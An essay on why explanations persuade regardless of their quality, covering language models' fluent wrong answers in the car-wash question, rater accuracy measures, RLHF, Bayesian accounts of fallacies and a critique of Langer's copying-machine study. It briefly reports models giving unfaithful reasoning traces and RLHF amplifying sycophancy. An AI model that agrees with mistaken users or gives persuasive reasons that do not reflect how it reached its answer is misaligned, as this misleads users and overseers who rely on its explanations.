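# Why explanations persuade regardless of their quality

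## When an explanation persuades without being good

People tend to accept a claim or grant a request more readily when it comes with a reason. This is often sensible, because a good reason is grounds for belief. But psychologists have found that empty, irrelevant or false reasons can have some of the same effect, and they have proposed several mechanisms to explain why. The subject has become more important in practice because AI systems built on language models give fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. An explanation, in the broad sense used here, is any reason, argument or account of steps that someone offers to support a request, a claim or an answer. Its quality is how well it supports its conclusion, which depends on whether it is true, relevant and valid, not on how it sounds.

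*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) records one wording of a question in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many language models have advised walking. In an example from IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, one model replied that the user would "spend longer starting the car, pulling out and finding a spot" than walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints two more such replies, from the chatbots Gemini and DeepSeek. Both give three numbered reasons for walking, and one adds the fair-minded concession that a person with mobility problems might drive.

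The reasons in these replies may all be true. Walking such a distance probably is quicker than starting a car. But they are irrelevant, because they concern how to cover a short distance, and the user wanted to get a car washed. (Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" setting switched off, so the example doesn't show how well the best systems perform.) Readers catch the error easily because they know what a car wash is for. A similar reply about an integral or a drug interaction may contain no error that a reader without the relevant knowledge could catch.

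### Four things to compare

How to interpret a study of explanations depends on what it compares them with. The simplest baseline is an answer with no explanation, such as "Walk." An empty explanation is phrased as a reason but adds no information, as in "Walk, because walking is the better choice." A plausible but wrong explanation, such as the remark about starting the car, addresses the particular case and seems to support the answer. A good explanation does support its answer, which for this question is the opposite one: "Drive, because the car has to be there."

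If people accept "walk" more often with an empty explanation than with none, they are responding to the form of a reason, or perhaps just to the extra words. If a plausible but wrong explanation persuades more of them than an empty one, they are responding to content, though they may still not notice whether it is any good. To test whether they respond to quality, a researcher has to compare plausible but wrong explanations with good ones. Comparing good explanations with none can't separate the effects of form, content and quality, because all three would increase acceptance.

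Good and bad explanations of AI answers are hard to compare because a wrong answer has no good explanation. If the right answers in a study come with good explanations and the wrong ones with bad explanations, readers may be reacting to either the answer or the explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed and swapping the explanation, with AI models in place of human judges. It compares plausible explanations, empty ones, and mismatched ones taken from a different question in the same field. The mismatched explanations keep the field's vocabulary but don't support the answer.

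Researchers who study AI systems also ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that led the model to its answer. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there, and a convincing account can leave out what actually influenced the answer. This distinction is especially relevant to reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) consider it unsafe to read a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, as people often do. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself.

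### Four kinds of response

"Persuaded" can describe several different responses, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. People can comply with a request, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, without forming any belief about the stranger's reason. They can find an explanation satisfying and still doubt its conclusion, as when an examiner gives a high mark to an essay that argues for the wrong answer. They can also believe a conclusion without any explanation, as patients do when they accept a diagnosis on a doctor's word. Finally, they can feel that they understand, as a student may after a clear lecture, even if they cannot reproduce the argument an hour later.

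For this reason, Palod and colleagues ask participants separately, for each problem, whether the AI's answer is correct, how much they trust the system on a seven-point scale, and whether the reasoning helped them see how the model reached its answer. Only the judgment of correctness affects their pay, so participants lose part of a bonus if they accept a wrong answer but lose nothing by calling the reasoning helpful.

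Complying with a request, believing an explanation, being satisfied with it and feeling that one understands it are different responses, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. An experiment on queues is evidence about compliance when little is at stake, and applying it to someone who accepts a wrong answer in chemistry takes further argument. Raters judge AI answers, often so that developers can train a model on the judgments, and their work can involve several of these responses. Marking an answer as right or wrong comes close to reporting a belief. When raters instead pick the better of two answers, they may be relying on belief, satisfaction with the explanation or a sense of having understood it.

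### Acceptance and discrimination

Even measuring belief requires two measures, acceptance and discrimination. Acceptance is how often people take an answer to be correct, whether or not it is. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also uses this definition. Suppose a rater sees 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, first without explanations and then with one of two kinds, A or B.

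| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance | Discrimination | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55% | 10 points | 55% |
| Explanation A | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 10 points | 55% |
| Explanation B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 40 points | 70% |

A judgment is correct when the rater accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without explanations, the rater accepts 30 right answers and rejects 25 wrong ones, for a score of 55. Explanation A makes the rater more likely to accept any answer. The rater then accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so the score stays at 55. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call rejecting accurate advice underreliance and accepting inaccurate advice overreliance. Explanation A reduces underreliance but increases overreliance by the same amount.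 Explanation B helps the rater distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The share of correct judgments is a poor guide when the system is usually right. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers are right, and the rater accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Explanation A then raises the rater's score from 58 to 70, because accepting an answer is usually correct. Yet the rater catches only 6 of the 20 wrong answers, down from 10. An explanation that only raises acceptance will therefore look helpful in any test where most of the answers are right.

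High acceptance also makes the system look more accurate than it is. In the original case, treating the rater's verdicts as the truth would put the system's accuracy at 75% with explanation A, when it is 50%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* corrects for this by subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the overall acceptance rate, then dividing by discrimination, which here gives (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.10 = 0.5. The formula can't be used when discrimination is zero, because the rater's verdicts then carry no information about how often the system is right.

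Research on AI answers also uses two other measures. The first comes from signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (d′) from their threshold for saying yes (the criterion, c). Cai and colleagues compute both by converting the rejection rates for wrong and right answers into positions on the standard normal curve. The difference between the positions is d′ and their average is c, with a lower c meaning greater willingness to accept. Explanation A moves c from −0.13 to −0.68 and d′ only from 0.25 to 0.32, while explanation B raises d′ to about 1.1. The small rise in d′ under A occurs because a given gap in percentage points corresponds to a larger distance on the normal curve near the ends of the percentage scale. The second measure, used by Palod and colleagues, is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is 45% without explanations, 47% with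 A and 33% with B, so it barely rises under A even though ten more wrong answers are accepted.

### How ratings train models

A rater's mistakes can affect more than the answers being rated, because developers train models on such judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would be expected to like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. Independent errors do limited damage to it, because raters who wrongly favour one answer are offset over many comparisons by others who wrongly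 favour its rival. Errors that raters share do not average out, and collecting more comparisons only fixes them more firmly in the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that this happens when raters work under stress. The same statistics apply to any bias that raters share, including one towards bad answers with persuasive reasons.

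Training can amplify a modest preference among raters, as some invented numbers show. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose a well-argued wrong answer over a bare right one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the wrong answer scores about 0.4 higher. Idealised training then multiplies the odds that the model gives the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power β, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often gives the wrong one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 5. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this kind of amplification for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are mistaken. Their proofs assume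 unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. RLHF is also just one part of current training, as Lambert explains. For problems with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly, without rewarding persuasive explanations.

### Candidate mechanisms

Why might an explanation raise acceptance whatever its quality? The main proposals predict different patterns of results.

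- Reasonable inference: if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, Bayes' rule tells a listener to believe a claim more on hearing an argument for it, and the effect should shrink once the listener learns that the source can argue for anything.
- Habitual compliance: people have learned that requests with reasons usually deserve a yes and respond to the form alone, so an empty explanation should work about as well as a good one when the request is small and lose its force when the request is costly.
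- Superficial cues: people who cannot or will not weigh an argument go by features such as its length, which should therefore sway inattentive readers most, while attentive readers respond to quality.
- Technical jargon: specialist vocabulary passes for expertise, so an irrelevant technical sentence should improve people's ratings of a bad explanation, and do so more for lay readers than for experts.
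- The illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they can in fact explain, so their self-rated understanding should drop when they have to write the explanation out.
- Coherence: people judge an account by how well its parts fit with one another and with the evidence, so the same facts should persuade more when someone arranges them as a story than when they arrive scattered.
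- Vivid detail: particulars make an account easier to imagine, so people should commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and find a longer chain of specific steps more believable although each step is another chance to be wrong.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and some lead to the same predictions. Habit and reasonable inference both imply that giving some reason persuades better than giving none, and their predictions differ only when the listener has grounds to discount the source. Jargon is a superficial cue, but it could also add to the illusion of understanding if readers mistake familiar-sounding terms for knowledge of how something works. The replies about the car wash combine a definite distance, numbered points and a consistent line of reasoning, so any of these might have convinced a reader. Telling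 the mechanisms apart requires experiments that change one such feature at a time.

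## What a reasonable listener should infer from being given an argument

A listener can reasonably believe a claim more strongly after hearing an argument for it, even if the argument turns out to be bad. Judging whether the change in belief is reasonable requires a standard for how much an argument should change someone's mind. Many psychologists who study reasoning use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief.

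### Bayes' rule and the strength of an argument

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should strengthen belief, a ratio below 1 should weaken it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.4 (their "prior") and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to 0.67. Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength should move them to 0.86 and then 0.95. The steps get smaller near certainty, even though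 each piece of evidence is equally strong.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) distinguishes how convinced a listener ends up from how much the argument changed their mind. A person who was already sure of a conclusion will still be sure after hearing a worthless argument for it. The likelihood ratio measures only what the argument contributes, so it is the better definition of the argument's strength.

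Hahn and Oaksford developed this approach to explain fallacies, the forms of argument that textbooks warn against because they seem correct but aren't. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006) points out that three classic fallacies have the same form as arguments that people widely accept. The fault in the textbook examples must therefore lie in their content. Their main paper, *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), presents experiments and a Bayesian theory of how an argument's strength depends on its content.

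### Arguing from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." People reason similarly, and sensibly, when they conclude that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

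How weakly a negative test result supports a drug's safety depends on the test. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and its selectivity is the probability that it detects none if the drug is safe. The likelihood ratio of a negative result, as evidence of safety, is the selectivity divided by one minus the sensitivity. If a test has a selectivity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the ratio is 4.75, and someone who was 50% sure that the drug is safe should become 83% sure. If the sensitivity is only 0.05, the ratio is 1 and the negative result is worthless, because the test comes out negative 95% of the time whether or not the drug is toxic.

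A positive result on the better test has a ratio of 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05), which would make the same person 94% sure that the drug is toxic. More generally, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) show in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* that, for someone who starts at 0.5, positive evidence is stronger than negative evidence whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet both conditions. They attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to people's low prior belief in ghosts and to the lack of any test that could detect one.

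People's judgments followed this pattern in two experiments. In the 2004 experiment, participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and fifty studies more convincing than one. Because that experiment covered only two topics, Hahn and colleagues ran another with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. The participants read short dialogues on four topics, such as the privatisation of public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the speakers should be. The researchers varied whether the argument was positive or negative, how reliable its source was, and whether the speaker was already "fairly convinced" or only "sort of" believed the claim. All three had the predicted effect, but source reliability had by far the largest. Ratings averaged 5.58 for arguments from a good source, such as a research body, and 3.21 for those from a poor one, such as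 passers-by interviewed on television. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while a more convinced speaker raised the average only from 4.32 to 4.47.

The ghost argument also moves from a lack of evidence against something to the conclusion that it exists. Even this can be reasonable. Suppose a colleague hasn't said that he is *not* coming to a staff picnic. That is uninformative if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but it implies that he is coming if everybody has replied. To test such cases, Hahn and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments with the same form as the ghost argument averaged 3.36 out of 10. The researchers note that this is significantly above zero, but that is weak evidence because nobody could give a rating below zero. The library case is stronger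 evidence, because there this supposedly fallacious form averaged 6.16, well above the 4.0 for an ordinary argument from missing evidence.

### Appealing to authority

A claim can also gain support from the person who makes it. To model this, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat a report as depending both on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is reliable. A reliable source passes on what the evidence shows, and an unreliable one speaks in favour of the claim half the time regardless. If the evidence itself has a likelihood ratio of 9 (a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false), the ratio for the report is

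(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74 / 0.26 ≈ 2.8

Evidence with a ratio of 99 raises this only to 3.9, and perfect evidence raises it to 4. Doubt about a source therefore limits how much its arguments should raise belief. On these assumed figures, a listener who starts at a probability of 0.5 should never go above 0.8 on this source's word, however good the argument sounds.

Reliability has at least two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. An honest amateur may not know the truth, so their opinion carries little information. A dishonest expert may know the truth and say the opposite, so a listener aware of the dishonesty should believe the claim less after hearing it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, represent these parts separately in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. In two experiments, participants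 rated how convincing a claim was with an expert behind it, and their ratings broadly matched the model's predictions. The same arithmetic can compare one expert with a crowd, which Hornikx, Harris and Boekema set out to do in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?* If the expert's opinion had a likelihood ratio of 9 and each layperson's had a ratio of 1.5, six laypeople would outweigh the expert, provided they had formed their opinions independently.

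Hahn and colleagues tested in 2009 whether people combine argument and source in the way the model implies. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read dialogues in which, for example, someone claimed that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". Both the source and the number of experiments affected how convinced the students thought the other person in the dialogue should be, and the two together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. This matches the calculation above, where better evidence is worth more if it comes from a better source.

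In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an invented energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. Each read one of three messages, sent by either an independent consumer watchdog or the same junk email address. The strong message gave percentages, named an ingredient called Z-156 and mentioned independent scientific tests. The weaker one relied on endorsements from athletes, and the very weak one on the drink's bubbles and its name. The source made a significant difference only for the message with the endorsements, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog.

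Hahn and colleagues consider these results compatible with the Bayesian account, because a more reliable source may add little once belief is high. That is possible, but average belief after the watchdog's strong message was only 7.6 out of 10, so it could have risen further. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the sources. If the source truly made no difference to the strong message's effect, the participants probably trusted the email too much, since a junk mailer can invent test results as easily as endorsements.

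### Arguing in a circle

A circular argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, since the conclusion follows from the premise, but it is useless as an argument. Restating the conclusion adds no evidence that would be more probable if the conclusion were true than if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's belief should not change.

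Most circular arguments are less obvious, because the conclusion is hidden in how the speaker interprets the evidence. Hahn and Oaksford compare two examples. One is that God exists because the Bible says so and the Bible is the word of God. The other is that electrons exist because physicists can see 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are the signature of electrons. Both interpretations presuppose the conclusion. The tracks cannot be signatures of electrons unless electrons exist, but they can still be evidence, because they may be more probable if electrons exist than if they don't.

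Suppose there is an 80% chance that electrons, if they exist, leave such tracks, and that physicists would then see tracks 95% of the time. If electrons don't leave tracks or don't exist, suppose something else produces tracks 10% of the time. The probability of seeing tracks is then 0.78 if electrons exist and 0.10 if they don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.8. Someone who gave electrons a 0.5 probability of existing should raise it to 0.89. The argument from the Bible differs mainly in that such a book could easily exist without being the word of God. Changing only the 10% figure, to 90%, lowers the ratio to 1.04, and belief rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The two arguments have the same form, but they differ in strength because they differ in how likely the evidence was to turn up anyway.

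Most people can recognise simple circularity. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, researchers had children and adults choose between a character who gave a circular argument and one who reported what they had seen. The adults and the children, from the age of three, more often believed the second character. A minority of the four- and five-year-olds and of the adults consistently preferred the circular argument, however. (Circular explanations also serve as test material in experiments on scientific jargon, where they are harder to spot.)

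### What an offered explanation is worth

The same reasoning applies to a listener who cannot judge whether an explanation is good but can tell that it is plausible. The plausibility is evidence about the answer, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the source gives plausible explanations for right answers compared with wrong ones. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show the size of the effect.

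Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, so the listener's prior for any answer is 0.6. Both give a plausible explanation with 95% of their right answers. The selective source also gives one with only 30% of its wrong answers, perhaps because it struggles to defend a mistake, while the fluent source gives one with 80% of its wrong answers.

| Out of 100 answers | Selective source | Fluent source |
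|---|---|---|
| Right, with a plausible explanation | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong, with a plausible explanation | 12 | 32 |
| Right, without one | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, without one | 28 | 8 |
| Chance of being right, with a plausible explanation | 83% | 64% |
| Chance of being right, without one | 10% | 27% |

For the selective source, a plausible explanation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and should raise belief from 0.6 to 0.83. For the fluent source, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and belief should rise only to 0.64. A listener who accepts every answer with a plausible explanation has a discrimination of 65 points (95 minus 30) with the selective source but only 15 (95 minus 80) with the fluent source. A missing explanation also marks 28 of the selective source's 40 wrong answers, but only 8 of the fluent source's.

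Someone who has learned from selective sources will therefore trust a fluent one too much, treating its explained answers as 83% likely to be right when only 64% are. The listener is wrong about the source but may be reasoning well from figures that used to be correct. If they can check the answers afterwards, they should notice fairly soon, because they would expect three or four errors among 20 explained answers and find about seven. Listeners who can't check won't have this evidence.

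They might even come to trust the fluent source more. Suppose they don't know how often it is right and try to work this out from how often its explanations sound plausible. The fluent source gives a plausible explanation with 89 answers in 100. At the selective source's rates, this would mean that it was right about 91% of the time, from (0.89 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30). The listener would then put the chance that an explained answer is right at 97%. In everyday life the first step is often sensible. Hahn and colleagues observe that the more thorough and structured a new acquaintance's argument is, the more of an expert people will take them to be. (Whether coherence is a good sign of truth is a separate problem, which researchers have studied with juries.)

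The likelihood ratio also depends on the listener, because an explanation that seems plausible to one person may not to another. A chemist will reject more bad explanations for wrong answers in chemistry than a layperson will, so an explanation the chemist finds plausible has a higher ratio.

### Objections to the Bayesian standard

Hahn and Oaksford argue that people with different priors can still agree on which of two arguments is stronger, and that if they disagree, they must also differ about the likelihoods. They are replying to the obvious objection that a theory that lets everyone start from a different belief might justify any reaction to an argument. With enough shared evidence, people's beliefs should also converge, unless someone started with a prior of 0 or 1, which no evidence can change.

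This reply defends free priors better than it defends free likelihoods. A researcher who knows only that participants found an argument convincing can often choose likelihoods afterwards that make the participants' ratings look reasonable. A stricter test would measure priors and likelihoods first and then predict the ratings. Harris and colleagues' work on expert opinion partly meets this standard, since it tests quantitative predictions and not just the direction of an effect.

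The philosophers Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis object that people seldom have exact probabilities to put into the formula. Hahn and Oaksford answer that rough values are often enough, and that varying them shows which ones matter. In the example of the two sources, reducing the share of right answers with plausible explanations from 95% to 85% lowers the selective source's figure only from 83% to 81%. The share of *wrong* answers with plausible explanations matters far more, and it is the figure a listener is least likely to know.

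It is harder to show that people follow the rule. Most of the experimental results show only that ratings rise when evidence or sources improve, not that they rise by the amount the rule requires. In the FIZZ experiment, Hahn and colleagues could in principle have calculated each participant's likelihood ratio from their two ratings, but they considered the 11-point scale too coarse. In older experiments with exact probabilities, participants watched an experimenter draw coloured poker chips from a bag and judged which of several known mixtures it held. They consistently changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may reasonably have distrusted the experimenter, who had often fixed the supposedly random draws in advance. This is plausible, but it also shows how an extra assumption about trust can reconcile a conflicting result with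 the rule. People who are cautious with poker chips could also still be overconfident about explanations, because participants could work out the likelihoods from the known mixtures, whereas someone reading an explanation has to guess them.

Another group of critics locates fallacies in how people conduct a discussion rather than in how strong their arguments are. Pragma-dialectics, a theory by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, defines a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules for resolving a disagreement reasonably. One rule lets anyone who questions a claim demand a defence of it. Someone who says that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them breaks this rule by shifting the burden of proof to the other side. In their 2005 paper, Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the problem without explaining it. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason to accept a claim, as when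 sensitive tests find no problem with a drug, and a speaker who gives a good reason has met the burden of proof. We therefore have to know whether the argument is weak before we can tell whether the speaker has shifted the burden. Arguments of the same form can also differ in strength within the same kind of discussion.

Walton makes a different case against probability. In one of his examples, a small man accuses a large man of assault. It seems implausible that the small man would attack someone who could easily beat him, but it also seems implausible that the large man would attack him in front of witnesses. Walton concludes that a claim and its opposite can both be plausible, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. Hahn and Oaksford see only conflicting evidence, which a listener eventually has to combine into one judgment. Suppose exactly one of the men hit the other, and someone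 gave one possibility a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. That person would be willing to pay $6 and $5 for two bets that each pay $10 if correct, and would lose $1 overall because only one bet could win.

The two approaches conflict less than these exchanges suggest. Hahn and Oaksford accept that discussions need rules, because the best argument may never come out if one side can silence the other. Walton proposed critical questions to ask about an appeal to expert opinion, and *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) turns a revised version of them into a Bayesian network. Some of the disagreement comes from asking participants different things. In *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, Oaksford and Hahn note that participants in pragma-dialectical experiments judge how reasonable a personal attack is, while participants in their own experiment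 judge how convincing it is. An attack on a speaker's honesty may break the rules of a discussion and still give the audience a good reason to believe the speaker less.

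## Field experiments on requests with empty reasons

By the Bayesian standard, a reason that adds no information should have no effect on a listener. In 1978 three psychologists reported a field experiment in which such a reason seemed to work as well as a real one. The experiment became the standard evidence that people respond to the word "because" whatever follows it, but it is much weaker evidence than its reputation implies.

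### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 adults who came to use a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat within sight of the machine and walked up just before each person put in their money. The experimenter then asked to go first, using one of three wordings:

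- Request only: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: the same request, followed by "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same request, followed by "because I'm in a rush".

Everyone who uses a copying machine has to make copies, so the second wording tells the listener nothing that the first doesn't. The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. These are the shares of people who agreed, with the numbers of people worked out from the published proportions:

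| | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large.

Langer and colleagues had predicted both halves of this pattern from the psychologist Robert Abelson's idea of a script, a sequence of events that a person has learned to expect in a familiar situation. Someone asked for a favour might follow the script "favour plus reason, so comply", noticing that a reason has been given without attending to what it is. The researchers called this mindlessness, meaning that people overlook relevant details because the situation looks like many they have met before. They still have to take in enough information to set off the script.

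Under their theory, people should also start paying attention when a request takes effort or when the message has an unfamiliar structure, as opposed to an unfamiliar meaning. Langer and Abelson had already found signs in 1972 that structure matters. They changed the order of the words in a request for help but kept the words the same, and compliance rates depended on which words came first.

### Letters and memos

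Two further experiments in the same paper applied the theory to writing. In the first, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory and 40 doctors from the Yellow Pages. It asked, for example, whether libraries or parks are the more enjoyable free entertainment. The cover letter either requested or demanded a reply, with or without a signature. The researchers assumed that people were used to signed requests and unsigned demands. Doctors returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with a familiar kind of letter and 32% of the others, while people from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers suggested afterwards that many of the people from the directory were office workers, who were used to different kinds of letter.

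Before the second experiment, the researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to find out which form was familiar. Of these, 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another form. The researchers reported this difference as significant, but it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in just one direction.

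It is also doubtful that the secretaries returned the memo mindlessly. Returning it took almost no effort, and for all they knew somebody needed the paper. Most returned it even when its form was unfamiliar, which suggests that the instruction itself mattered more than its style.

### How much the numbers can support

The copying-machine result looks different when both sizes of favour are combined. Of the 40 people who heard each version of the request, 15 (37.5%) agreed when it gave no reason, 20 (50%) when it gave an empty reason and 25 (62.5%) when it gave a real one. Each 12.5-point increase has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of about 11 points. Langer and colleagues reported the overall effect of the wording as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(2, 108) = 3.02, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053.

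The theory predicts that an empty reason will help only with small favours, so combining the rows is a slightly unfair test of it. But the evidence on small favours comes from very few people. The 33-point gap between an empty reason and no reason amounts to five people, and its standard error is about 14 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The researchers' own test for small favours did reach significance, with F(1, 114) = 6.35, but it pooled the empty and real reasons and compared them with the bare request, so part of its strength came from people who had heard a real reason.

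The script theory requires the effect of an empty reason to change with the size of the favour. An empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for small favours and did not raise it for large ones, so the estimated interaction between reason and favour size is 33 points, with a standard error of about 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 70 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction or a very large one. An experiment would need roughly 200 people across these four groups, compared with 80 in the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 33-point interaction. If the true interaction were half as large, it would need about 800.

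Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With a standard error of 14 points, a difference has to reach about 28 points to be significant. Any significant result will therefore look large, even if the true effect is modest.

The claim that an empty reason works as well as a real one has another weakness. Only one person refused in each of the two groups that heard a reason for a small favour, so the real reason could hardly have done better. If the request had been slightly harder to grant and the empty reason had produced, say, 75% compliance, a better reason might have raised it further. Large favours left room for such a difference, and compliance was 18 points higher with the real reason than with the empty one. But that difference was not statistically significant (0.05 < p < 0.10), so the experiment gives only weak evidence that people started to weigh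 reasons when the favour was larger.

The design also has problems. The researchers did not assign the size of the favour entirely at random, because it depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought. People asked for a small favour had longer copying jobs than those asked for a large one, and may have differed from them in other ways. The linguist Mark Liberman notes in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009) that students, academics and office staff probably all used the machine, and that staff may have had different jobs to copy and different demands on their time. He adds that the bare request was shorter than the others, and that the empty reason was so silly that people may have given in out of pity or a reluctance to argue.

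A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a man who knew them ran the rest. More people complied with the woman. Langer and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the two experimenters, but the groups were so small that they could have detected only a very large difference.

### From an interaction to a rule

Most readers know the experiment from summaries that leave out the large favours. The writer James Clear gives only the figures for small favours and concludes that Langer "proved" that people will do something as long as they can justify it, even with a reason that makes no sense. ScienceBlog's *The power of because* reports that 95% of people let someone cut in if that person gave some reason. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* did much to make the study famous, cites it as evidence that people like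 to have reasons for what they do.

Daniel Kahneman made a similar mistake in 2003, in the revised version of his Nobel lecture. He wrote that people at the machine rejected requests without a reason but accepted "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation". A Language Log post compares this with the table. People granted 37.5% of the bare requests overall and 60% of those for small favours. They refused half of the requests with an empty reason, and 76% of those for large favours. A reader of the post defended Kahneman by arguing that he was discussing situations in which people don't monitor their own thinking, so only the small favours were relevant. That would excuse his claim about empty reasons but not his claim about bare requests, because most people granted a small favour without being given a reason.

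Liberman's broader complaint is that Kahneman turned a difference between groups into a statement about how people behave. Suppose an empty reason raises agreement to small favours from 60% to 93%. Assuming the reason puts nobody off, 60 people in 100 would have agreed anyway, 7 would refuse either way, and 33 agree because of the reason. "People comply when they hear a reason" is literally true of the 93, but the reason made no difference to most of them.

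### Folkes's studies and the reply

The first published challenge came from the psychologist Valerie Folkes. Her paper *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reported four studies testing whether people at copying machines respond to what a reason says. She distinguished reasons the speaker can control, such as "because I don't want to wait", from uncontrollable ones, such as "because I feel really sick". In the first study, 82 people complied less often when the reason was controllable. The second and third studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests Langer and colleagues had used. People again complied less often with controllable reasons, and neither study reproduced Langer's 1978 pattern. In the fourth, Folkes told 69 undergraduates to think carefully about the requests, and took the resulting pattern of compliance as a sign of in-depth processing.

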